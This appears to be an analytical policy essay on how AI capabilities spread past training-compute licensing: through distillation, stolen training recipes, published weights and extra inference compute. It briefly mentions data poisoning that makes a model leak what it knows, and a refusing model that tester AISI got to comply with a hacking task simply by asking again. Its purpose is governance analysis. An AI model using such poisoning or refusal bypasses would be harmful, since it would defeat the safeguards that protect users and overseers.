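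Developers often use the newest form of distillation, on-policy distillation, to transfer skills from their own models rather than a rival's. The student writes an answer and the teacher grades every token of it. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) explains that developers now train separate experts in mathematics, coding and other fields from one base model, then use this method to merge their skills into a single student. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) tested on-policy distillation on small models and found that it made a single attempt more accurate, but never as good as the best of many attempts before distillation. Smaller students also stayed further below the teacher. In those tests, distillation mostly made existing ability more reliable. Training on a teacher's own answers may have a different limit, since it shows the student solutions that it would never have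 written.

If student models depend this much on their own pre-training, a training-compute threshold still partly constrains anyone who wants a model as broadly capable as those at the frontier. It is less of a constraint on someone who wants a single dangerous skill, because that is where distillation saves the most compute. In September 2026, Anthropic warned that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking, as Ruberry reports. Z.AI had evidently caught up in that skill, but nobody has shown how much distillation contributed.

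Unlike theft of the weights, distillation requires the teacher model to be available to customers. If a developer keeps its strongest model for internal use, rivals cannot distill it.

### What providers can do, and what it costs their users

To make copying harder, providers can show customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. In *The Distillation Game*, student models learned less from summaries than from full reasoning, but still learned something. Customers who see only a summary can't check how the model reached an answer or find the step where it went wrong.

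The NSA, CISA and FBI suggest checking for unusual account use, such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and subscriptions with more traffic than one person could produce. But distillers can spread their requests across many accounts. Anthropic's figures from February average about 670 exchanges per fraudulent account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks.

Fraudulent accounts are also rare, so even an accurate detector mostly flags innocent people. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, 24,000 of them fraudulent, and a detector that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 21,600 distillers and almost 100,000 ordinary customers. The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. A provider that did this with such a detector would give worse answers to many paying customers without telling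 them. Academics would be at particular risk, since they often distil commercial models for legitimate research.

Companies can detect more distillation attacks by sharing information. According to Fudan University, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began doing so in early 2026 through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubts that the American government's plans will deter Chinese developers. Defences against distillation lose value as open-weight models improve, because anyone can run an open-weight model privately as the teacher and record all its reasoning.

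### Stealing the recipe

A rival can also copy the methods that produced a model. RAND calls these algorithmic insights, meaning new techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Since such improvements cut the compute needed for a given capability about threefold a year, a stolen recipe that is t years ahead of the thief's own has this effect:

- compute needed with the recipe ≈ compute needed without it ÷ 3^t

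A run that would have taken 10^26 FLOP takes 1.1 × 10^25 with a recipe two years ahead and 3.7 × 10^24 with one three years ahead. The latter is well below the EU's threshold. Distillation could reduce the compute further, although the two savings overlap when the recipe includes distillation. The formula also gives only an average saving. Epoch AI notes that some innovations save more in larger runs, so a developer with few chips may gain less from them.

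A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use a stolen training recipe. The recipe, however, improves every model the thief trains afterwards. RAND gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. Anyone who stole this method before it was published could have made all their later language models much more useful.

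RAND identified 44 ways to steal insights. They include the 38 from its study of weights, in the same nine categories, and six new ones:

- drawing secrets out of employees in conversation
- learning them from former employees
- surveillance from outside the offices
- surveillance from inside
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoning training data so that a model later leaks what it knows

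Most of the additions work because people carry insights in their heads. A company can confine weights to a few servers, but its methods also appear in code, documents, chat messages and meetings, and many engineers need to know them to do their jobs. Some of the most valuable methods are also the easiest to explain. RAND's experts thought that the attention mechanism behind today's language models could have leaked through an overheard phone call. Outsiders can infer other methods from a product's behaviour.

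Limiting outgoing data is one of the better ways to protect weights, but it is useless for protecting the training recipe. A limit that would make secretly stealing 1 TB of weights take two years would let out a 100 kB document describing the recipe in six seconds.

The 20 experts RAND consulted rated several kinds of attack as feasible even for amateurs, including using exposed passwords and approaching former employees. The main defence is to divide knowledge into compartments so that no employee knows everything. RAND sets out five levels of protection, matched to the same five classes of attacker it uses for weights. The fourth level includes limits on foreign travel, reviews of employees' social media posts and remote work only from approved places. The fifth bans remote work on protected methods and may require living quarters on site. Researchers make progress partly by combining ideas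 from different projects, so strict compartments would slow the work they protect. The experts largely agreed that such measures were needed and had drawbacks, but not on whether the protection was worth those drawbacks.

Methods also spread without theft. Epoch AI points out that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some with several times less compute. A rival that knows something works knows where to focus its effort, but it still has to find out how to do it. MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs.

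## Published weights and how long training control delays their spread

A developer has to train a model before publishing its weights, so a training licence binds open-weight developers as much as anyone else. A dangerous open-weight model can appear without anyone breaking the rules only if its training run was below the threshold, the licence allowed publication, or the developer works in a country outside the regime.

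Training controls would not delay the publication of a model's weights if the model is below the compute threshold, the rules allow publication, or the developer is outside the regulator's jurisdiction. All three cases would be common today. Epoch AI estimates that training took 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3.2, 4.9 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 5.8 × 10^24 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. These were among the best open-weight models of their time, and none used much more than half the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B crossed that threshold, but EU law places conditions on such models without forbidding their publication. Most leading open-weight developers are Chinese, so an American licensing requirement would not apply to their training runs.

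Training the largest open-weight models probably now takes more compute than the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The compute estimate for Kimi K2.5, which has 32 billion active parameters, implies about 30 trillion training tokens. If Kimi K3, which has 104 billion active parameters, was trained on the same number of tokens, its training took about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. A licence requirement at 10^25 FLOP could stop the next such model, but only if the Chinese government enforced it.

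### How far open-weight models lag

Open-weight models have usually reached a given level of ability later than closed ones. Estimates of this capability lag range from about three months to a year.

| What the estimate compares | Published | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, 2023 to 2025 | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, January to May 2026 | May 2026 | 4 months |
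| Nine public benchmarks | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 | mid-2026 | 3.4 months |
| British government hacking tests | mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch's hacking index, GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Models that fit on one gaming GPU | August 2025 | 6 to 12 months |

Epoch AI produced four of these figures and lists them in *Open-weight models*. The comparison of public and private benchmarks comes from *How far behind are open models*, and the British figure comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The Artificial Analysis figure is from *How far behind is open-source AI?*

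The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day in the period, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model and finds the most recent date on which the frontier was not significantly ahead of it. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculates them on many random resamples of the data. An open-weight model counts as having caught up if it scores higher than the frontier model in at least 5% of the resamples. This rule favours open-weight models, and requiring them to have the higher score outright would increase the lag from four months to six.

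How far Kimi K2.6 lagged depends on which test is used. It scored 151.6 in April 2026, above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). On the stricter test, it was therefore at least five months behind when it came out. But its score's uncertainty range is 148 to 159, so it could count as level with Gemini 3 Pro on the looser test.

The choice of benchmarks affects the measured lag even more. *How far behind are open models* divides each benchmark into steps, usually of five percentage points, and counts the months between the first closed model to pass each step and the first open one. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several steps in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 passed the same ones in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. On private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot download, the lag is nearly twice as long as on public ones. Developers of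 open-weight models probably train more on public test questions, or similar ones, which raises the models' scores more than their general ability.

The lag measured on private benchmarks could also be overstated. Testers often run Chinese models on third-party servers to keep their questions secret, and a faulty set-up there can lower scores unnoticed. OpenAI has had access to part of FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and this may have raised the closed models' scores.

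Researchers disagree on whether the lag is growing. *How far behind are open models* finds that it was shortest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the Artificial Analysis index and finds that the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, then fell to between 2 and 3.5 months. V3 and R1 came out less than a month apart, so the trend depends heavily on which release a chart starts from. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, which averages four benchmarks, puts V3 about level with GPT-4o, then seven months old. Since the same model can be seven or ten months behind depending on the index, a change from three months to four is weak evidence of a trend.

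The 3.4-month lag on the Artificial Analysis index is between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the model that matched it, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.AI. American open-weight developers may be further behind. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 141 in August 2025, while Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, released eleven days earlier, scored 146. A regime that covered China as well as the United States and Europe might therefore face a slower group of open-weight developers.

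### Hacking ability and small machines

General indexes may understate the lag in the skills that worry governments. AISI tested Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, on 70 short hacking tasks, and it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Long tasks require planning and recovering from mistakes as well as hacking skill, and AISI could not tell which of these limited GLM-5.2.

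AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so open-weight models had narrowed the gap. However, the closed models they matched all predate April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it was released, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. By October, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind.

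The estimate for a gaming GPU includes the time needed to fit an ability into a small model. Epoch AI compared closed models with open ones that run on a single card costing under $2,500. EXAONE 4.0 32B, from the Korean company LG, scored 74% on the science test GPQA Diamond in July 2025, almost matching the 75% that OpenAI's o1 reached seven months earlier. Small models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, so Epoch AI thinks the real lag may be somewhat longer. Epoch AI's list of work on open-weight models, which runs to the end of October 2026, contains no newer figure for gaming GPUs.

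### Why the lag may be longer than it looks

All these estimates measure the lag from when a closed model is tested or released, but the developer has the capability earlier. Suppose a company uses a new model internally for three months before selling it, and an open-weight model matches it four months after that. The measured lag is four months, although the capability has existed for seven. The estimates also omit models that developers withhold for safety or commercial reasons. A licensing authority that tested models before release would know about these capabilities before the public did.

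Benchmarks also favor tasks that a program can mark automatically. *How far behind are open models* suggests that large closed developers have more varied data and more feedback from business customers, so their advantage in everyday work is probably greater than benchmarks show. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that leading Chinese founders think a shortage of compute leaves China roughly two years behind the United States. The founders have an interest in asking for more chips, but they also know their own models better than outside testers do.

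Other errors make the lag look longer than it is. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models it tested, but a determined attacker would. Someone with one harmful purpose also only has to wait until an open-weight model is good enough for that purpose, which may happen well before it matches the frontier overall.

### The access effect and the performance effect

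In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explained why capabilities spread even while the leaders stay ahead. Better algorithms and cheaper chips reduce the cost of reaching a given level of performance, so more developers can afford to reach it (the "access effect"). The same improvements let every developer get more performance from its existing budget (the "performance effect"). The developers with the most compute also benefit, and they usually discover new capabilities first.

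Suppose one company can afford 10^26 FLOP and another 10^24, and that better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year. Then:

- years until a capability fits under a threshold = ln(original compute ÷ threshold) ÷ ln 3

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, it falls tenfold in ln 10 ÷ ln 3, or about 2.1 years. By then a company training with 10^24 FLOP can do what used to take 10^25, and a larger one training with 10^26 can do what would have taken 10^27. The larger company is as far ahead as before, but a capability that used to take 10^25 FLOP no longer needs a licence under a threshold of 10^25, because it now takes 10^24. After another 2.1 years it takes 10^23.

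Epoch AI's data allow a rough check on the threefold rate. GPT-4 was trained with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and scored 126 on the index in March 2023. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a sixth as much, and scored 133 in December 2024. Over those 21 months, the compute needed for a given score therefore fell by a factor of at least 2.8 a year.

Other pairs of models suggest that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls much faster. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about an eleventh of the estimated compute. A threefold yearly gain in efficiency would explain only a factor of 1.7. Distillation and tuning to benchmarks may account for part of the difference, as may error in the compute estimate for GPT-5, which Epoch AI labels speculative.

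The benchmarks show a lag of months because open-weight developers today are free to train models as large as they can afford, and they learn from the leaders' outputs and published methods. The formula gives a delay of years because it assumes that every country enforces the threshold and no licence allows publication. Under those conditions, with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP would reach unlicensed developers after about 2.1 years, or in under eight months if distillation cut the compute they needed by a further factor of five. While major open-weight developers remain outside the regime, licensing adds little or nothing to the existing lag.

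An authority could lower its threshold threefold every year to keep up with better algorithms. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would fall to about 3.7 × 10^23 after three years. Since chips also get cheaper, the chip cost of a training run at the threshold would fall from Heim and Koessler's $7 million to about $90,000. University departments and small start-ups would then need licences, so the authority would have more than a few developers to oversee.

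A hard cap may also lead many developers to reach a dangerous capability at about the same time. If nobody is allowed to train above 10^25 FLOP, the richest developers can't use their money to stay ahead of everyone else who can afford a run at the cap. A licence that lets a few supervised companies train above it preserves the early warning that Pilz, Heim and Brown expect from the leading developers.

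### What the law says about publication

In January 2025, the Biden administration created a US export category, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule exempted published weights, and *The open-weight paradox* criticises it for leaving out most open-source development. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which wrote the rule, judged that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, since protecting them would achieve little. In May 2025, under President Trump, the bureau announced that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to comply.

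In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5, but later reversed the decision. Lawfare calls these the first American export controls on an AI model rather than on chips. The White House has since set up a voluntary review of certain closed frontier models for hacking risk. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the review reportedly does not cover open-weight models so far, whether American or foreign.

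A US law against publishing weights would also face a First Amendment challenge. In 1999, a federal appeals panel ruled in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that the government could not require a licence to publish encryption source code. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that source code is protected speech. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

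It is harder to argue that weights are speech than that source code is, because programmers write and read code to exchange ideas, and nobody can read billions of numbers that way. But researchers publish weights so that others can study them, and a publisher could argue that this is scientific communication. A limit on training would be easier to defend than a ban on publication, because it regulates the use of machines before there is anything to publish. A licence that allowed training but forbade publication would still raise the speech question.

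The EU does not ban publication either. Its AI Act excuses providers of free and open-source models from some paperwork, but not if the model has systemic risk. Providers of open-weight models above 10^25 FLOP therefore have the same duties to test and reduce risk as providers of closed ones. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to protect the weights of such models until they publish or delete them. A company that intends to publish must assess the risks first, because it cannot withdraw the model afterwards.

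China has more influence over the spread of open-weight models than either. In July 2026, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, described a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had discussed restricting overseas access to the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI, and that the options went as far as barring public release. In October, Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers models deployed overseas but not access through a provider's servers. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration process for releasing models openly, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

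### The case for publishing

Published weights allow research that a hosted service does not. AISI, which tests models for danger, says some of its safety research requires access to the weights. With the weights, outside researchers can examine how a model works internally and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. They can't count on this with a hosted model, because the company can change or withdraw it at any time. Users can also run a published model without sending confidential data to anyone.

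Competition brings prices down. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated that Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that open access makes it easier for many kinds of people to take part in AI development. These benefits matter more under a training licence, because customers have few alternatives if only a few companies may train the strongest models. Published weights would then be one of the main checks on those companies' power.

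Supporters compare open weights to open-source software. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that many technology companies signed, points out that most of the internet relies on open-source software and that the American military uses it. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* describes the argument that many outsiders can find security problems a developer misses. Cybersecurity defenders also use open-weight models. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach involving OpenAI.

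Governments have their own reason to want models that nobody can switch off. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 the day after the American controls on Fable 5, and advertised it as one that any company could download and run on its own hardware. According to Lawfare, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen a day later. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that if fear of open models keeps American developers from publishing their own, Chinese developers will supply the world instead.

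### The case against publishing

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it permanently loses the power to block a dangerous use, ban a user or withdraw the model. Training the model to refuse harmful requests offers little protection, because anyone with the weights can often reverse that training cheaply. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a hacking task, AISI got it to comply without reversing the training, by asking again a few times.

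Open-weight models cannot be fixed after release the way open-source software can. When someone finds a flaw in an open-source program, the maintainers publish a fix and users install it to protect themselves. When a developer publishes a new version of an open-weight model, the old copies still work, and the people most likely to misuse them have good reason to keep them. Outsiders also cannot find a dangerous ability by reading the weights as they would read code. They have to test for it, and a developer could let them do so before publishing the weights.

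Attackers may benefit from published weights sooner than defenders. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each, before users received the updates. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. On this view, delaying publication by a few months would help the hospital a good deal, even if the same capability eventually becomes public.

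Open weights also give a country only partial independence, because it can keep the models it has downloaded but still depends on foreign developers for better ones. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (October 2026) describes Beijing's draft controls as a potential shift away from its long support for open-weight models. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply, but is not doing so now. If Beijing did cut it off, a government that relied on Chinese releases would have an ageing model and no way of training its own.

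### Deciding model by model

Much of the disagreement is about which models should have their weights openly released. Anthropic, which critics accused of wanting to ban open-weight models, says it has never advocated a ban and calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release, in which a developer may open a model further as it shows that doing so is safe. Cheung and Wang think Beijing is also moving towards tiers, with free release of basic capabilities, security reviews for frontier ones and domestic use only for the most sensitive.

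A training licence could make publication a separate decision, taken after testers have examined the finished model. The licensing authority would compare the model with the best weights already public. If the model added no dangerous capability to what anyone could already download, refusing publication would protect nobody. But each more capable foreign release would raise the level of dangerous capability the authority had to accept, so its standard would depend partly on developers it could not regulate.

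## Capability gained by spending more computation on each task

Test-time compute is the extra inference a user runs on one task to get a better result. It makes a model more capable without changing its weights, whereas theft, publication and distillation give weights to new holders. A training licence does not cover test-time compute, and under the lighter regime anyone may buy the hardware for it.

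### Ways of spending more computation

Developers and users have four main methods, which they often combine:

- Longer reasoning: the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which lets it divide a problem into parts and correct its own mistakes.
- Repeated sampling: the model attempts the same task many times, and a checker, such as a program that runs the model's code, picks out an attempt that works.
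- Search: the model proposes several possible next steps, a scoring program or another model rates them, and the system continues from the best ones. AlphaGo Zero chose its moves in a similar way.
- Parallel agents: several copies of the model work on different parts of a task or try different approaches, and one copy combines the results.

Longer reasoning became standard after OpenAI released o1 in late 2024. Developers train reasoning models to make good use of the extra tokens they generate. According to figures that Ruiloba Portilla cites, a model without this training would have needed about ten times as much training compute to do as well on three tests of science and mathematics.

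Long tasks need a lot of tokens however efficiently the model works. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares agents' token use with the time a skilled person would need on 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks. A task that would take the person a minute takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions.

### Why repeated attempts need a checker

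Suppose a model has a probability p of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Then:

- chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Raising that chance to 99% takes 459 attempts. On average, though, only one of every 100 answers is right. A program that tests every answer can find it. A user who has no such program and picks an answer at random still has only a 1% chance. Taking the most common answer helps only if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, which is unlikely at 1%.

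The checker also has to be accurate. If it accepts 1% of wrong answers, 100 attempts produce on average one right answer and one wrong answer that passes the check, so half of the accepted answers are wrong.

Real attempts are not fully independent either, because a model that lacks knowledge a task requires will fail it every time. If p is 2% for half of the tasks and zero for the rest, the average is still 1%, but 100 attempts at each task solve only 43% of them.

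*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models benefit from extra tokens. It tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five tests with far more tokens than usual. It also compared one long run with ten runs that each got a tenth of the tokens, counting the ten as a success if any succeeded.

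| Test | Usual and largest token budget | Gain from the larger budget | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million; 10 million | 11.7 points | 63% | 65% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000; 5 million | 11.9 points | 42% | 61% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million; 10 million | 1.3 points | 66% | 72% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million; 30 million | 0.3 points | 67% | 70% |
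| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000; 10 million | 0.3 points | 50% | 78% |

The gains on the two programming tests were small partly because the budgets were already large. On HealthBench, however, using 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. Making ten separate attempts raised the score, but only because the researchers could pick the best one using physicians' marking criteria, which a patient asking for advice would not have.

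McFadyen and colleagues also let the models submit several answers in one run. On Humanity's Last Exam, later submissions added 25 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was right, and 9 points when they did not. Even the 9-point figure overstates the gain, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct. On FrontierMath and TerminalBench, this feedback made no significant difference. In both tests, models have programming tools and can check some of their own work.

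Hacking and programming are well suited to repeated attempts because an exploit or a program either works or fails within seconds. AISI suggests that gains may be weaker where feedback is absent, delayed or noisy. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, cautions that the gains depend on the task and on how results are verified.

### Running a model as if it had more training

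Toby Ord's first argument against training-compute thresholds, in the same Forethought essay as the argument about repeated improvement, is that a user can run a model trained below the threshold so that it performs like one trained above it. Ord offers a rule of thumb, in orders of magnitude (OOM):

- effective OOM of training = actual OOM of training + 0.7 × OOM of extra inference

For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the normal inference, this gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model should perform like one trained with almost 10^27 FLOP. MIRI's treaty would permit this training run but ban a run even one-hundredth the size of the one the model appears to match. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a similar illustration, in which repeated sampling and longer reasoning let a model trained with 10^24 FLOP do what would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training.

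The main weakness in the argument is that most methods stop helping after a certain point. Ord acknowledges that a model of GPT-4's level might be unable to use most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference compute, but expects the limits to rise quickly. As evidence, the essay cites OpenAI's o3, which used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini on a test of visual puzzles and was still improving. But o3 was also a better model than o1-mini, so the comparison doesn't show how much a single model gains from 10,000 times the inference compute.

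Existing models give more direct evidence, though it is selective. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, report that Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, which has only 4 billion parameters, performed about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini by repeatedly combining its own draft solutions into better ones. They also note that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Training DeepSeek-V3.2 took less than half the compute specified in the EU's threshold.

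*The Inference Gap* (Caparelli Piochi, ICML 2026) uses DeepSeek-R1 as its main example. R1 took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train and matched the reported performance of o1, so a model below the EU's threshold could reach the frontier of its day. The comparison doesn't show that inference made up for less training compute, because o1 also reasoned at length.

### Exchange rates between training and inference

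Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that a developer could save about one order of magnitude of training compute by using one to two orders of magnitude more compute on inference. Ord (2025) restates this estimate in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, equating a tenfold increase in inference compute with a 3- to 10-fold increase in training compute, and says the gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude.

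According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), using 2 to 3 orders of magnitude more inference compute generally saves about 2 orders of magnitude of training compute, after which capability usually stops improving. In mathematics and coding, the paper estimates that 5 to 6 orders of magnitude more inference compute saves 3 to 4 orders of magnitude of training compute. It bases these rates on earlier experiments not designed to measure the trade-off. In one coding test, for example, making 1,000 times as many attempts had the same effect as using over 100 times as much training compute.

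If these rates are right, Ord's example would need more than the 10,000-fold increase in inference that he assumes. Extra inference could make a 10^24 FLOP model perform like a 10^26 FLOP model on general tasks, but not like a 10^27 FLOP one. On mathematics and coding, it could match a 10^27 FLOP model with roughly 100,000 times the usual inference. A training run of 10^27 FLOP is far above every threshold in MIRI's treaty and the EU's law.

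Pistillo and Villalobos measure the increase in inference compute relative to what a model of that size normally uses, and a smaller model normally uses less. When a developer trains each model at the best balance of parameters and data, the number of parameters grows with the square root of training compute, so a 10^24 FLOP model should need about a tenth as much computation per token as a 10^26 FLOP model. Running the smaller model with 100 to 1,000 times its normal inference compute takes only 10 to 100 times as much computation per task as running the larger model normally.

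A developer who expects to use a lot of test-time compute can also train the model with that in mind. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) counts training and repeated attempts against one compute budget, and finds that the best choice is a much smaller model trained on much more text. A cap on training compute doesn't prevent this. Two developers could both train at the cap, but the one with the smaller model could make many more attempts per task with the same inference compute.

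### Ruiloba Portilla's test

Ruiloba Portilla tested Ord's argument using public results from Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The data covered GPQA Diamond, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, Humanity's Last Exam and a test of reasoning over long documents. For each test, Ruiloba Portilla sorted the results into eight bands by number of tokens used and averaged the ten best scores in each band.

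In every half-year release period with enough data, scores rose with the number of tokens, but each further increase added less, and eventually scores levelled off or fell. Newer models scored higher for the same number of tokens, and on most tests they could use more tokens before their scores levelled off. The gain from each tenfold increase in tokens showed no consistent trend across release periods.

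Ruiloba Portilla then divided the models by training compute. Models trained with more compute scored higher at any number of tokens, so a developer needed both training and inference to reach the top scores. On GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to score 70%, while those trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million.

Ruiloba Portilla calls this difference 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25. But 1.6 million divided by 111,300 is 14.4, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. Substituting inference for training therefore takes somewhat less extra computation than 1.4 orders of magnitude would imply, though the corrected figure is still within Villalobos and Atkinson's range.

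| Estimate | Extra inference | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson | 10 to 100 times | about 10 times |
| Ord's rule of thumb | 10 times | 5 times |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, general tasks | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 times |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, mathematics and coding | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| Ruiloba Portilla, GPQA Diamond, corrected | 14 times as many tokens | 10 times |

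The last row counts tokens, not FLOP. If both models were the best size for their training compute, the one trained with a tenth of the compute would have about a third of the parameters and use about a third of the FLOP per token. Using 14.4 times as many tokens would then take only about 4.5 times as many FLOP. This is only a rough correction, because actual models differ from the ideal size and very long reasoning adds further computation.

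The comparison has other limits. Each band contains different models, so scores may rise from one band to the next because the models are better as well as because they use more tokens. All four tests have answers that a computer can mark, and extra reasoning helps most on such questions. On the other hand, the data come from single runs of each test, so they do not show what repeated sampling with a checker could add, which Ruiloba Portilla names as a question for further study.

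OpenAI's two gpt-oss models allow a closer comparison because they were released on the same day and users can set both to low, medium or high reasoning effort. Epoch AI estimates that gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much compute to train as gpt-oss-20b. The larger model scored higher on every test at every token count.

How much each model gained from extra tokens depended on the test. On SciCode, which tests scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests customer-service tasks with tools, the smaller model gained more. The larger model generally gained more on harder tests, but these figures are imprecise because they use only two effort settings per model.

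Ruiloba Portilla concludes that inference replaces training most effectively on harder tasks. The gpt-oss results suggest the opposite, because extra reasoning widened the gap between the models on the harder tests. A developer kept below a threshold could catch up most easily on tasks that its model can already partly do. This makes Ord's first argument weaker for new and difficult capabilities than for ordinary ones. The problem remains because extra inference still raises what any given model can do, and a threshold based on training compute alone doesn't count that increase.

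### What unrestricted hardware adds

The lighter regime places no limit on how much inference anyone can buy. Repeated attempts at a task are also easy to spread out because each one runs independently. A user can run them on unconnected machines in different places, or one after another on a single machine.

But the user pays for the extra computation on every task. OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra (Patience, 2026, *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*). At that price, one attempt of 50,000 tokens would cost $2.50, and a hundred would cost $250. The hundred attempts would cost $20 at the $4 per million that Moonshot charged for Kimi K2.6. Two Mac Studios generating 15 tokens a second would need almost four days to produce the same 5 million tokens. A data-center rack could run all the attempts at once and finish within minutes.

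A cost on every task matters much more to a company with many customers than to someone with a few tasks. The GPQA figures give an idea of where the balance lies. Suppose a task takes 10,000 tokens with a 10^25 FLOP model and 144,000 with a 10^24 one, and both models have the best size for their training compute:

- larger model: about 5.8 × 10^15 FLOP per task
- smaller model: about 2.6 × 10^16 FLOP per task

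The smaller model uses about 2 × 10^16 FLOP more on each task but saves 9 × 10^24 FLOP in training, so it takes less computation overall until it has done about 440 million tasks. A popular service could reach that number quickly, so a commercial developer would usually prefer to train the larger model. Someone with only a thousand tasks would use less computation by training the smaller one.

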